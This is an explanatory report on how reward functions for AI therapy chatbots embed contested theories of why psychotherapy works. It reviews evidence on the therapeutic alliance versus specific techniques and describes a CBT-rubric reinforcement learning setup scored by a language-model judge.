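# Specifying rewards when experts disagree about what causes benefit

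## What does a reward encode, and what do therapy experts disagree about?

Reward specification means deciding what kind of behaviour an AI system's training will strengthen. This is easy for a chess program, because anyone can check who won, but much harder for a system that should help people. Developers have to define "helpful" in a form that a computer can apply to thousands of conversations an hour, and in many fields the experts they would consult disagree about what causes the benefit.

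Psychotherapy, the treatment of mental distress through conversation and guided exercises, is a well-documented case of experts disagreeing about what causes a benefit. Hardly anyone in the field doubts that it works. *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) lists depression, anxiety disorders and eating disorders among the conditions for which randomised trials show a benefit. But researchers have argued since the 1930s about why it works. Some credit specific factors, meaning techniques particular to one therapy, such as exposure, in which patients face what they fear, or the restructuring of thoughts in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment aimed at unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. Others credit common factors, the features that all therapies share, such as a trusting relationship and the expectation of getting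 better. This argument used to matter mainly to people who train therapists, but it now also matters to people who train chatbots, because a chatbot's training has to reward something, and many of the obvious candidates are either specific or common factors.

### How a score becomes a habit

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece according to probabilities. Billions of adjustable numbers determine those probabilities, and training changes the numbers. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training discussed here, the model writes a reply and a rule called the reward function gives it a score. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly so that replies similar to the high-scoring ones become more likely, and the process repeats many thousands of times. Anything the developers want that the score doesn't reflect has no effect on this stage of training.

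Some reward functions take one line of code, such as one that gives a point if the reply to a suicidal user contains the number of a crisis line and nothing if it does not. Nobody can write such a line for empathy, so developers often collect human judgements instead. Therapists might read many pairs of replies, each pair addressed to the same patient, and mark the better reply in each. Developers then train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict those marks. It can score millions of replies that no therapist will read. Those scores can reflect whatever the therapists looked for, including their theory of therapy.

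Therapy is meant to make a person's life go better, perhaps months later. Developers can't observe that benefit at the moment of scoring, so they reward a measurable proxy instead. There are two kinds of proxy for good therapy. An outcome reward depends on whether the person improved, whatever the method. For example, it could be based on how far a patient's score on a depression questionnaire falls over eight weeks. A process reward depends on whether the system followed a theory of therapy, for instance by helping the patient test a gloomy prediction against the facts.

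Every process reward assumes a mechanism of benefit, the causal path by which an intervention makes people better off. Process rewards still look safer than outcome rewards because a rater can apply them at once, reply by reply. But awarding points for testing gloomy predictions makes sense only if testing them makes patients better. In mathematics, where developers also reward individual steps, a checker can confirm that a step of a proof is valid. No comparable check exists for a sympathetic remark, which counts as a good step only if some theory connecting sympathy with recovery is true. An outcome reward doesn't require assuming a mechanism, but it does require assumptions about which changes count as improvement and whether the questionnaire measures them.

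### Goals, mechanisms and measurements

Two experts reviewing the treatment of a woman who has panic attacks on trains could disagree about its goal. One might think the therapy has succeeded when the attacks stop, while the other thinks it has barely begun until she understands what they were about. They could also agree that the attacks should stop but disagree about the mechanism, with one crediting the train journeys she took as exposure exercises and the other crediting the therapist she had come to trust. Or they could agree on the goal and the mechanism but disagree about measurement. For example, they might both believe in restructuring thoughts and watch the same recording, but one sees skilful restructuring where the other sees a therapist arguing with a patient.

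This report concerns the disagreement about mechanism, which differs from a conflict of values because evidence could show that someone is wrong. If researchers ran every trial anyone could ask for, at least one of the experts who disagreed about what stopped the attacks would turn out to be mistaken, while those who disagreed about the goal might go on disagreeing without either having made a mistake. A compromise between conflicting values can be fair, since each party gets some of what it wants, but fairness is no reason to compromise between causal theories. A reward halfway between two theories is good only if patients do well under it, and evidence that separates the theories is worth gathering.

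In practice, disagreements about the goal of therapy are hard to separate from disagreements about how it works. In an interview with Greg Arnold for Psychotherapy.net, Bruce Wampold, a well-known defender of common factors, complained that trials of treatments for obsessive-compulsive disorder measure almost nothing except symptoms, although people with the disorder are often isolated and out of work. The treatment that best reduces symptoms might not be the best one for quality of life. This dispute is about the goal, but it changes which facts count as evidence about the mechanism, so the parties have to agree on the goal before they can argue clearly about what works.

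### The Dodo bird verdict

The psychologist Saul Rosenzweig opened the argument with *Some Implicit Common Factors in Diverse Methods of Psychotherapy* (1936). Psychoanalysts, Christian Scientists and therapists who relied on persuasion could all point to cures, and each school took its cures as proof of its theory. Since the theories contradicted one another, he reasoned, a cure was poor evidence for any of them. For example, psychoanalysis might work because the patient, in dealing with the analyst, unlearns some bad social habits. A successful analysis would then support Pavlov's account of conditioning better than Freud's account of childhood, even if the analyst believed Freud's.

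Rosenzweig suggested that the rival treatments might share catharsis, the hard-to-describe personality of a good therapist, and a consistent system of ideas around which patients could reorganise themselves. He thought it mattered little whether that system was psychoanalysis or Christian Science. He added that the parts of a personality are so closely connected that changing any significant part will affect the whole, so a therapist with a partial theory can still do good.

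Rosenzweig opened the paper with a line from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the Dodo's ruling after a race: "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes." Later writers turned this into the "Dodo bird verdict", the claim that all therapies do about equally well. Rosenzweig only assumed equal outcomes, "for purposes of exposition", though Cuijpers and colleagues write that he observed them. In the next sentence he called the assumption "not well-founded", because some treatments very likely suit some cases better than others. In a footnote, he wrote that the many cases in which every method fails equally were a far more pressing problem.

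The psychiatrist Jerome Frank developed the idea into a full theory in his book *Persuasion and Healing* (1961). *The Process of Change in Psychotherapy* (McAleavey and Castonguay, 2015) summarises the four features Frank found in every therapy: a helpful relationship, a healing setting, a rationale or "myth" that explains the patient's trouble, and a "ritual" that follows from the myth and that the participants believe will help. In Frank's theory, these features help by making the patient less alienated and more hopeful, stirring emotion, and giving chances to learn, practise and feel competent. The theory has a place for technique, since therapists need a ritual, even if several different rituals would work.

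Rosenzweig's assumption became an empirical claim in 1975, when Lester Luborsky and two colleagues reviewed the outcome studies and borrowed the Dodo's line for their conclusion. In a passage that Castonguay (1993) quotes, they said the most potent explanation for the ties between therapies was the major elements they share, above all a helping relationship with a therapist.

### Wampold's contextual model

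The most developed common-factors theory today is Wampold's contextual model. *How Important Are the Common Factors in Psychotherapy?* (Wampold, 2015) describes an initial bond between patient and therapist, which must form before the rest of therapy can work, and then three pathways to benefit. The first is the real relationship, a human connection with someone caring and sincere who will not walk away on hearing something shameful. The second is expectation. Patients arrive with an explanation of their distress that offers no way out, the therapist supplies one that does, and they come to believe they can do what recovery requires. The third is the specific ingredients of the treatment, which get patients to do something healthy, such as thinking less bleakly or mending a friendship.

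Therapy can help through the pathways of expectation and healthy action only if there is a therapeutic alliance, meaning that the patient and therapist have a bond and agree on goals and tasks. Patients who think the exercises are pointless will not expect much from them and will probably not do them.

Wampold thinks patients need an explanation and a plan as well as a good relationship, although people often shorten his view to "the relationship is what heals". He told Arnold that patients who simply sit with an empathic therapist, with no explanation and no plan, do much better than people who get no treatment, but worse on the problems they came with than patients in a coherent therapy. Unlike the other camp, he denies that a technique works by repairing the particular deficit its inventors had in mind, so he expects any credible treatment, delivered by a skilled therapist who believes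 in it, to do about as well as any other. A reward built on his theory would still give a higher score for having a clear plan, but it would score a good CBT plan and a good psychodynamic one (the kind of therapy that descends from Freud) equally.

### The case for specific techniques

Defenders of technique think the Dodo was judging the wrong race. DeRubeis, Brotman and Gibbons (2005), in *A Conceptual and Methodological Analysis of the Nonspecifics Argument*, compare the question "which therapy is best?" to asking whether insulin is better than an antibiotic without naming the disease. Once researchers ask about one disorder at a time, they argue, winners appear. Their list has four:

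- exposure and response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which patients face a trigger and hold back the ritual that usually follows
- cognitive therapy for panic disorder
- exposure therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder
- cognitive behavioural group therapy for social phobia

In treating panic, cognitive therapy outperformed a relaxation treatment in three separate studies, one of them run by the relaxation treatment's inventor. DeRubeis and colleagues call such results "existence proofs" that techniques can make a difference. They grant that patients' hopes or therapists' enthusiasm might explain a single result, but think this unlikely when the result is repeatedly replicated.

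They also reject the common-factors camp's inference that if two therapies work equally well, they must work through what they share. Two families of antidepressants, one presumed to act on the brain's norepinephrine system and the other on serotonin, relieve depression about equally well, and hardly anyone concludes that both work through whatever pills have in common. Two therapies could likewise reach the same result by different routes, each based on a sound insight into the disorder. The logic holds, because equal outcomes are compatible with both a shared mechanism and two separate ones, and so cannot alone show which is at work.

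Wampold argues that the winning treatments were not tested against serious competitors. He told Arnold that exposure and response prevention has never been compared with another legitimate treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and he predicts that a focused psychodynamic therapy would do just as well. Much of the dispute depends on whether relaxation training and supportive counselling count as fair comparisons. If they do, some techniques matter a great deal, but if they don't, the results may show only that a convincing treatment beats an unconvincing one.

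### Those who want both

A third group rejects the choice between technique and relationship. In *Change in Psychotherapy*, Castonguay and Grosse Holtforth (2005) replied to DeRubeis and colleagues as cognitive-behavioural therapists who were glad to see their own techniques defended but objected to how the question was framed. They argue that a technique always reaches the patient through a relationship and takes part of its meaning from it. The relationship can also be the object of technique, as when a therapist tries to repair a quarrel with a patient. And some techniques are themselves common factors, since nearly every school offers patients a new understanding of their troubles. Castonguay and Grosse Holtforth also ask colleagues to drop the older label "nonspecific factors" because it suggests something vague and secondary, when researchers have defined the alliance carefully and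 built reliable instruments to measure it.

McAleavey and Castonguay go further and suggest that neither sort of factor can exist without the other in most face-to-face therapy. Guil, Romero-Moreno and Tejeiro (2023), in *Active components in psychotherapy*, describe a similar integrative model, in which common factors create the conditions for change and techniques give it structure. People who hold this joint position do not always distinguish its weaker form, that both sorts of factor contribute, from its stronger form, that neither works without the other. Most people in the debate could accept the weaker claim. The stronger one predicts that a warm therapist with no method and a skilled technician with no warmth will both fail.

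The argument continues. The December 2025 issue of The Behavior Therapist, a journal of the Association for Behavioral and Cognitive Therapies, carried Maria Loumpourdi's article "Good Therapy or Good Theater?", on separating CBT's specific effects in depression from placebo and shared factors.

The same dispute appears in writing on AI therapy. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* treats the large contribution of common factors as widely accepted. Herbener and Damholdt (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*, don't take a side because they find the evidence inconclusive, but they point out that the contextual model raises a special difficulty for machines. If part of the benefit comes from a sincere relationship, that part may depend on what patients believe about the thing they are talking to, and a better-worded reply may not change that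 belief. A developer who uses a process reward can't stay neutral in this way, because the reward has to give some weight to warmth and some to technique, even if that weight is zero.

### A model with ten units of effort

A small piece of arithmetic makes the positions easier to compare. Imagine an AI therapist with 10 units of effort to spend on a patient. It spends *a* units on alliance (listening, warmth, agreeing on what to work on) and *t* units on technique (exposure exercises, say), so that *a* + *t* = 10. The patient's benefit depends on which theory is true:

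- On the common-factors theory, benefit = √*a*.
- On the specific-factors theory, benefit = √*t*.
- On the joint theory, benefit = the smaller of √*a* and √*t*.

The square root gives effort diminishing returns. One unit of the right kind of effort gives a benefit of 1, but a benefit of 2 takes four units. Under the joint theory, the scarcer ingredient limits the benefit, so extra warmth doesn't help a patient whose treatment has too little technique.

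The model is an illustration, not an estimate. Nobody has measured a unit of alliance, and the 10 and the square roots were chosen for convenience. The formulas also simplify the experts' views. Wampold wants a coherent treatment as well as a bond, but √*a* includes only the bond. DeRubeis and colleagues accept that therapists who cannot form a working relationship rarely succeed, which √*t* leaves out. The joint formula takes a strong version of the view that both ingredients matter, in which neither can replace the other. The fixed budget also exaggerates the trade-off between them, because a single act can serve both. For example, a therapist who rides the train with a frightened patient is carrying out exposure and earning her trust at the same time.

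## Why has research not settled what makes psychotherapy work?

The three formulas make different predictions, but trials have not shown which one is right. Researchers have compared therapies with each other for half a century. They have also measured alliances, scored therapists' technique from recordings and tested treatments with some components removed. They now have fair estimates of how closely many of these factors correlate with recovery, but they know much less about which of them cause it.

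### Comparing one therapy with another

Luborsky's 1975 review, which adopted the Dodo's line as its verdict, counted how many studies found a statistically significant difference between two therapies and how many did not. But small studies often miss real differences. Sanders (2026), in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Ottawa, cites an estimate that studies in many areas of clinical psychology miss small effects four times out of five. Counting the results of such studies makes two therapies look equally effective even if one is somewhat better.

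Meta-analysis pools many trials into one weighted average. Smith, Glass and Miller used it in *The Benefits of Psychotherapy* (1980) and found that therapy works. Readers also took the book as support for the Dodo bird verdict, the claim that all therapies work about equally well, because its "verbal" and "behavioural" therapies had about equal effects. But the verbal group combined cognitive with psychodynamic therapy, although cognitive therapists usually see their work as related to behavioural therapy. Sanders thinks most of the book's other results don't support that verdict.

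Wampold and colleagues set stricter rules in 1997. They included only trials that directly compared two "bona fide" therapies, meaning ones that trained therapists deliver in earnest and that have a recognised rationale. Because neither therapy in a pair was a natural baseline, they gave each difference a plus or minus sign at random and measured how widely the differences spread around zero. They found no more spread than chance would produce if the therapies were equally effective. Critics replied that most of the trials had compared one form of CBT with another, which made similar results likely.

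Sanders repeated the analysis with 165 trials and 13,370 participants and found that the differences between therapies varied far more than chance would produce. He then averaged the sizes of the differences, ignoring their signs, and got g = 0.27. Like the similar statistic d, g measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations, which lets researchers combine trials that used different questionnaires. A gap of 0.27 means a random patient from the better therapy has a 57.6% chance of being better off afterward than a random patient from the worse one, where 50% would mean no difference.

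Even that probably overstates the typical gap. Two identical therapies would rarely get exactly the same results in a trial, and these chance differences can't cancel out when the pooled figure ignores which therapy did better. In a trial with 65 participants, the median size in this collection, they would differ by about 0.2 on average by chance. Larger trials are less noisy and count for more in the pooled figure, so chance doesn't necessarily explain most of the 0.27, but Sanders is right to call it an upper limit.

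Therapies from different schools also did not differ reliably more than therapies from the same school, such as two versions of CBT. The average difference was 0.28 between schools and 0.24 within them. When Sanders kept the signs of the differences and compared CBT with all the other schools, CBT was ahead by 0.15. Its lead was 0.19 on symptoms of the main disorder at the end of treatment, and he found no reliable lead on secondary symptoms or general wellbeing. The trials had a high risk of bias overall, so none of these figures is very secure, but they suggest that some treatments are better than others and that a treatment's school is a poor guide to which.

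An average over all disorders could still hide what DeRubeis and colleagues expect, which is that some therapies work better than others for particular disorders. In the Ottawa data, the average difference between therapies was 0.18 for depression, 0.29 for anxiety disorders and 0.35 for trauma, which partly fits their claim. But it was only 0.20 for obsessive-compulsive and related disorders, where they see one of the clearest cases of a therapy outperforming others.

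Other reviewers also disagree. Sanders found 53 meta-analyses of head-to-head trials from November 1997 to June 2025. About a third concluded that the therapies were equivalent, about 55% concluded that they were not, and the rest were mixed. Reviews of the same disorder can disagree. For depression, Caselli and colleagues (2023) found differences among short-term psychodynamic therapy, CBT and supportive therapy, while Smith and Hewitt (2024) found CBT and psychodynamic therapy equally effective at the end of treatment.

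Even if everyone agreed that different therapies work equally well, the mechanism would still be open, as DeRubeis and colleagues argued using two families of antidepressants as an example. In the ten-unit model, suppose benefit is √*a* + √*t*, where *a* is the units spent on alliance and *t* the units spent on technique, so that each helps independently. A therapy that spends 9 units on alliance and 1 on technique produces 3 + 1 = 4, and a therapy that does the reverse produces 1 + 3 = 4. The totals are equal, but most of the benefit comes from alliance in the first therapy and from technique in the second. Sanders adds that if one therapy clearly did better, this wouldn't show that its technique was responsible, because it might simply be better at building trust or hope.

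### Does a good alliance come before recovery or after it?

The main evidence for the alliance, the other camp's favourite factor, is a correlation. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, pooled 295 independent samples, covering about 30,000 patients, and found a correlation of r = .278 between the alliance and how well patients did. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variation in patients' outcomes that goes along with variation in the alliance, which is about 8%. This does not mean that the alliance supplies 8% of the benefit.

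The correlation appears almost everywhere researchers have looked, and only 2% of the samples had a negative one. It was .20 in CBT, .24 in psychodynamic therapy and .28 in interpersonal therapy, but those differences could easily be due to chance. In 23 samples of patients who had therapy by internet, email, video or phone, it was .275. Chatbots would need their own trials to show whether anything similar holds for them.

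But recovery might produce a good alliance between patient and therapist, rather than result from it. A patient who feels much better in week ten has good reason to agree that "my therapist and I respect each other", an item from a widely used questionnaire. Alliance ratings from the last few sessions correlated with outcome at .30, and ratings from the first five sessions at .22, as one would expect if improvement raised the ratings. Another explanation, from Flückiger and colleagues, is that things measured close together in time usually correlate more. The early figure is better evidence that the alliance has a causal effect, since patients have had less time to improve, although five sessions can be a good part of a short treatment.

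A third factor might also explain why patients with a stronger therapeutic alliance tend to improve more. Patients who are less ill, or who make friends easily, could find it easier both to bond with a therapist and to get well. In 66 studies, researchers reported the correlation between alliance and outcome before and after adjusting for such differences, including early improvement. The adjustment lowered it only from .25 to .22. That counts against the idea that the alliance is a mere by-product, but researchers can adjust only for what they measured.

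A better design follows the same patients from session to session to see whether a patient whose alliance is stronger than usual for them one week has fewer symptoms the next. Comparing patients with themselves rules out the effects of stable differences between patients, but not of temporary changes, such as a new job that improves both a patient's mood and their opinion of the therapist. Flückiger and colleagues cite five studies of this kind in support of a causal role for the alliance. In at least one of the five, however, the alliance did not predict later improvement. Feeley, DeRubeis and Gelfand (1999) followed a small group of depressed patients in cognitive therapy and found that therapists' use of concrete techniques did.

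An experiment would settle the direction of causation, but researchers cannot ethically assign patients to a bad relationship with a therapist. They could train only some therapists in building alliances, but the training would probably improve other skills as well. They would also have to decide what to train, because the studies in the meta-analysis used 39 different measures of alliance, and the best established of these share less than half their variance.

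### Following the manual

If techniques cause the benefit, therapists who deliver them faithfully should get better results. Researchers divide this fidelity into adherence, the extent to which a therapist does what the treatment prescribes, and competence, how skilfully the therapist does it. Raters usually score both from recordings of sessions. In 2010 Webb and colleagues pooled 32 samples and found correlations with outcome of .02 for adherence and .07 for competence, neither distinguishable from zero.

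In *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (2022), Power, Noble and colleagues updated this with 62 studies. They added a third rating, integrity, which in principle combines adherence and competence with a check that the therapist is not drifting into another therapy. They also separated the studies that accounted for which therapist treated which patient. This matters because a gifted therapist's patients may all do well, whatever the manual prescribes.

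| Rating | Correlation with outcome, ignoring who treated whom | Correlation with outcome, taking it into account |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | .06 (37 samples), not significant | .04 (8 samples), not significant |
| Competence | .17 (32 samples) | .03 (7 samples), not significant |
| Integrity | .15 (4 samples) | .23 (3 samples) |

Adherence has little relation to outcome. The correlation is slightly higher for young patients, but still small. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence and outcome*, found a correlation of .096 across 29 results, which explains less than 1% of the variation in outcomes. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, a meta-analysis of trials that compared humanistic therapies with others, found that adherence made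 no difference to how the therapies compared.

The results for competence are harder to interpret. Its correlation of .17 seems to disappear in the second column, but those seven samples had only 517 patients, and the plausible range of −.15 to .21 includes .17. The correlation of .23 for integrity is encouraging, but it comes from 405 patients, has a plausible range of .01 to .43, and is based on studies that defined integrity in different ways.

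The results for CBT alone look stronger. An earlier meta-analysis, summarised in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, found correlations between competence and outcome of .38 for depression and .24 for mixed disorders, though from only seven studies. The link is less clear in ordinary clinics. *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression* reports no association in a study of 43 CBT therapists and 1,247 patients. According to *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes*, the same study also found that the most competent tenth of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst.

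Even a firm correlation between competence and outcome would not show that technique causes the benefit. Experts often rate CBT sessions with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which has eleven items scored from 0 to 6. Its items cover understanding and collaboration, along with the focus on thoughts and the strategy for change, so a therapist can earn points by being good with people. Webb and colleagues found a significantly smaller link between competence and outcome in studies that controlled for the therapeutic alliance. Only about 12% of the samples in the 2022 review controlled for it.

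Reverse causation is a problem here too, though people raise it less often than they do with the alliance. A motivated patient who does the homework makes a therapist look competent. When a study had rated sessions at several points, Power and colleagues used the rating closest to the end of therapy. By then, the patients who are recovering may be the easiest to treat well.

Weak correlations don't prove that technique is unimportant, either. Researchers running clinical trials train and supervise therapists to work in much the same way, so technique may vary too little to correlate strongly with outcomes. The relationship may also be curved. In a study of counselling for cocaine dependence, Barber and colleagues (2006) found the best outcomes at medium adherence to the treatment manual, which suggests that following it too loosely or too rigidly may do harm.

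Barber and colleagues (2008) found in another study of cocaine dependence that adherence mattered more when the alliance was weak. This counts against the strong version of the joint theory, in which extra technique can't help a patient whose alliance is too weak. It is only one study of one addiction, but it suggests that technique can sometimes make up for a poor relationship.

### Taking treatments apart

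Correlations leave these questions open because nobody controls which patients get a good alliance or a skilful therapist. In a component trial, researchers control which parts of a treatment patients get, either by giving some the full treatment and others a version with a part missing, or by adding a part to a standard treatment.

Neil Jacobson and colleagues ran the best-known trial of this kind in 1996. They randomly assigned 150 people with major depression to one of three treatments. One group had full cognitive therapy, another had the same therapy without the work on deeply held beliefs, and the third had only behavioural activation, in which patients plan and carry out more rewarding activities. The groups did about equally well, both at the end of treatment and six months later. Behavioural activation alone even changed negative thinking as much as the full therapy did.

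That result challenges the theory that therapists must work directly on thoughts to relieve depression. But it doesn't show that common factors are responsible, because behavioural activation is itself a specific technique. The trial was also small for its purpose. With 50 patients in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.56 or larger, which is twice the upper limit from Ottawa. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.27, they would need about 215 patients in each group.

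Pooling trials helps somewhat. *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, 2013) combined 66 component studies. Removing a component made no reliable difference, while adding one improved outcomes at the end of treatment by an effect size of 0.14. So some components probably help a little, but most single trials are too small to show which. Factorial trials, which vary several components at once, can test the same components with fewer patients.

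Component trials also can't test both camps' claims equally well, because a researcher can remove a technique from a treatment manual but can't remove the relationship from a conversation with a human therapist. The closest substitute is to compare a full treatment with supportive counselling, which raises the earlier dispute about whether such counselling is a fair comparison.

### Researchers have favourites

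The researchers who run psychotherapy trials often helped develop one of the treatments or trained in it. Their allegiance can bias a trial without any dishonesty. The preferred therapy may get a more enthusiastic supervisor, the rival may be delivered in a weakened form, and a disappointing result may go unpublished. In 1990, Robinson and colleagues compared treatments for depression and found that cognitive and behavioural therapies beat a mixed group of "verbal" ones, but the advantage disappeared when they took the researchers' allegiance into account.

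Sanders scored each lead investigator's allegiance to each therapy from −3 to +3. Each extra point of difference in allegiance between a trial's two therapies was associated with an extra 0.05 in the gap between their results at the end of treatment. A four-point preference would therefore go with a gap of 0.2, which is most of the average difference between therapies. But this analysis used only the size of the differences, not their direction, so it can't show that the favoured therapy did better. When he included direction and compared CBT with other families of therapy, the estimate was again 0.05 per point but no longer reliable.

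It is also unclear what such a correlation means. Researchers may come to prefer a therapy because they have seen it work. On Wampold's theory, a therapist's belief in the treatment is part of what makes it effective, so a trial with enthusiastic therapists measures a real effect of their enthusiasm. Adjusting for allegiance might therefore remove either a bias or an active ingredient. Results that go against the researchers' hopes are the most persuasive. In Jacobson's trial, the therapists favoured full cognitive therapy, but it did not outperform the other treatments.

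Reviewers have allegiances too. Wampold and Adam Horvath both co-wrote the meta-analysis on the alliance, and Horvath helped create the most widely used alliance questionnaire. John Hunsley, who supervised the Ottawa thesis, had co-written a 2002 critique of the Dodo bird verdict. These allegiances can matter because reviewers decide which trials to include and how to group them, and those decisions affect the results, but they don't make the reviewers' numbers wrong.

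### What it would take to prove a mechanism

In *Mediators and Mechanisms of Change in Psychotherapy Research* (2007), the psychologist Alan Kazdin set out the requirements for showing that a factor in therapy causes improvement. The factor should be strongly associated with improvement, and other researchers should be able to replicate that association. There should also be evidence that this factor, rather than some other, accounts for the change. The factor has to change before the symptoms do, and more of it should bring more improvement. Experiments should manipulate it directly, and researchers should be able to explain how it works in a way that fits what else is known. Kazdin did not expect one study to meet every requirement, so the case has to build up across many.

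The link between the therapeutic alliance and improvement has replicated well, and there is some evidence that the alliance comes first. Its experimental support is weak, and because it overlaps with empathy, hope and agreement, it is hard to show that the alliance in particular is responsible. Techniques have better experimental support because researchers can randomly assign patients to exposure or relaxation. But each treatment is a whole package, including a rationale that patients may find more convincing than the alternative. Fidelity studies also don't show that patients improve more when therapists use more of the technique.

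Cuijpers and colleagues applied a similar list in their 2019 review and concluded that no factor on either side meets it. In their view, nobody yet knows whether therapies work through common factors, specific factors or both. A factor can fail the test simply because nobody has run the right experiment. Still, a developer who rewards either warmth or technique is relying on an unproven mechanism.

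### Why percentages can't settle it

Textbooks and training courses often divide the outcome of therapy into percentages. The most quoted split comes from Michael Lambert, who in 1992 attributed 40% of improvement to things outside therapy, 30% to common factors such as the relationship, 15% to expectation and 15% to technique. He based these numbers on his reading of the literature, not on a formal calculation. It would be a mistake for a developer to use them as weights in a reward, with twice as many points for a good relationship as for good technique, even if the research behind them were much better.

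More careful figures have the same problem. Power and colleagues list estimates of how much of the variation in outcome is associated with several common factors: 7.8% for empathy, 7.7% for the alliance, 5.7% for agreement on goals, 5.3% for genuineness, 3.1% for positive regard and 1.4% for the credibility of the treatment. These add up to 31%, close to Lambert's 30%, but the sum is meaningless because it counts much of the same variation several times. Agreement on goals is part of the alliance by definition, and an empathic therapist will tend to score well on most of the other factors.

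An invented example shows why no clever calculation can repair this. Suppose that alliance and technique matter equally, and that one standard deviation more of either raises the outcome by 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose too that therapists who are good at one tend to be good at the other, with a correlation of .5. The variation they explain together is then

0.3² + 0.3² + (2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.27, or 27%.

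A researcher who measures only the alliance, or only technique, will find that it explains 20% of the variance in outcomes. If researchers measure both, whichever factor they credit second adds just 7%. The last term in the sum, worth 9%, exists only because the two are correlated, and the data give no basis for assigning it to either.

Causes are even harder to separate when they interact. Under the joint theory, benefit is the smaller of √*a* and √*t*. Without a fixed budget, every therapist in one clinic might put 4 units of effort into technique, while their effort on alliance varies from 1 to 4. Benefit then varies from 1 to 2, and alliance explains all of the variation. If every therapist in a second clinic puts 4 units into alliance and effort on technique varies instead, technique explains all of the variation, even though the mechanism is the same in both clinics.

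These percentages of variation explained reflect how therapists and patients differed in a particular set of studies. An ingredient that everyone received equally explains no variation, even if therapy would not work without it. Copies of one chatbot differ from each other far less than human therapists do, so the percentages would not apply to them.

### What both camps accept

Both camps agree that therapy beats no treatment and that patients who have a better alliance with their therapist tend to do better, although they explain this correlation differently. Differences between therapists account for about 5% of the variation in patients' outcomes, according to an estimate that Power and colleagues cite.

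There is also fairly wide agreement that the two kinds of factor help each other. Power and colleagues describe them as interwoven. For example, a therapist's warmth can help an anxious patient go through with a frightening exposure exercise.

Both camps give some weight to the working relationship and to a coherent method, so both would expect a therapist, human or artificial, to do badly with neither. They disagree about which is worth improving next when a therapist already has a fair amount of both.

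## How does a theory of therapy become a training objective?

Although the two camps still disagree, many developers of AI therapists have borrowed a rating scale or a set of principles from one school of therapy. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of doing this for CBT. The system it describes turns the CTRS, the eleven-item scale on which experts rate CBT sessions, into a reward.

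### One round of training

A round begins with a simulated patient, a language model instructed to play someone with a particular history and set of beliefs. One profile describes a man who gets excited about projects, then loses confidence and abandons them. He thinks he has no value unless other people acknowledge his work. Huang and colleagues started with 106 profiles and used a program to expand them to 13,093.

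The chatbot being trained is Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion adjustable numbers. Its instructions describe it as a professional CBT therapist and specify a colloquial, concise style. The chatbot and the patient take five turns each, roughly equivalent to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy.

Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then acts as the judge. It reads the whole conversation with the CTRS scoring guide and gives each item a score from 0 to 6. It also looks for four safety violations: giving medical advice, failing to address a crisis, failing to address abuse, and failing to address serious trouble in coping with daily life. The reward uses nine of the eleven items:

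reward = (sum of the nine scores, each divided by 6) − 0.1 × (number of safety violations)

A conversation that scores 3 on every item and contains one violation therefore earns 9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.4.

The chatbot holds four conversations with each patient, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO compares their rewards to decide which to reinforce. GRPO reinforces or discourages every word the chatbot wrote in a conversation equally, so a good ending can reinforce a clumsy opening. The full run used 17,920 conversations, took less than four and a half hours, and cost about $700, mostly for the judge. Even a small company could afford to train a chatbot in whichever school of therapy it preferred.

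### Higher scores, but no patients

Two CBT-trained clinicians, both co-authors, rated 20 conversations from the untrained chatbot and 20 from the trained one without knowing which was which. The average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to a rise from 0.9 to 3.4 on the CTRS's own scale, where 3 means satisfactory. The judge's scores rose almost identically, from 0.16 to 0.59. An outside clinician who rated half of the same conversations found a larger difference, with scores of 0.19 for the untrained chatbot and 0.69 for the trained one.

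In the clinicians' ratings, the average rate of safety violations across the four kinds also fell, from 0.38 to 0.20. They still judged that the trained chatbot failed to address a crisis in 20% of conversations, down from 50%.

An example on the TherapyGym project page shows how training changed the chatbot. A patient describes recoiling in body and mind when trying to talk about certain fears. The untrained chatbot explains that the brain is remembering past pain and reassures the patient that this isn't weakness. The trained one asks, "what thought flashes through your mind in that exact moment?" It later suggests a small experiment for the week, sitting for five minutes with someone the patient finds hard to open up to.

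A CBT therapist would probably prefer the second version. A therapist who gives more credit to the relationship might think the question came too early. The experiment can't show which version helps more, because simulated patients have no depression to recover from. Huang and colleagues state that their results do not establish any improvement in real patients' symptoms.

Rewriting the chatbot's instructions also raised its score, though less than reinforcement learning did. In a separate comparison on the same nine items, the judge scored the untrained chatbot at 0.23 and the one trained with reinforcement learning at 0.59. Rewriting the untrained chatbot's instructions in response to the judge's feedback, without changing the model, raised its score to 0.49. Training it to imitate transcripts of human CBT therapists lowered its score to 0.15. Imitation may be a poor way to train such a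 small model, but human therapists also spread agenda-setting and homework over an hour, so many of their individual replies contain neither.

### What the rubric and the weights assume

The theory first enters the training objective through the rubric. Three of the reward's nine items (understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration) describe what therapists of any school would call a good relationship. Four others (agenda, focus on key thoughts and behaviours, strategy for change, and homework) describe how CBT therapists in particular work. The remaining two, feedback and pacing, could belong to either group. A psychodynamic therapist who set no agenda or homework and used no CBT strategy could lose up to four-ninths of the points, however much the patients improved.

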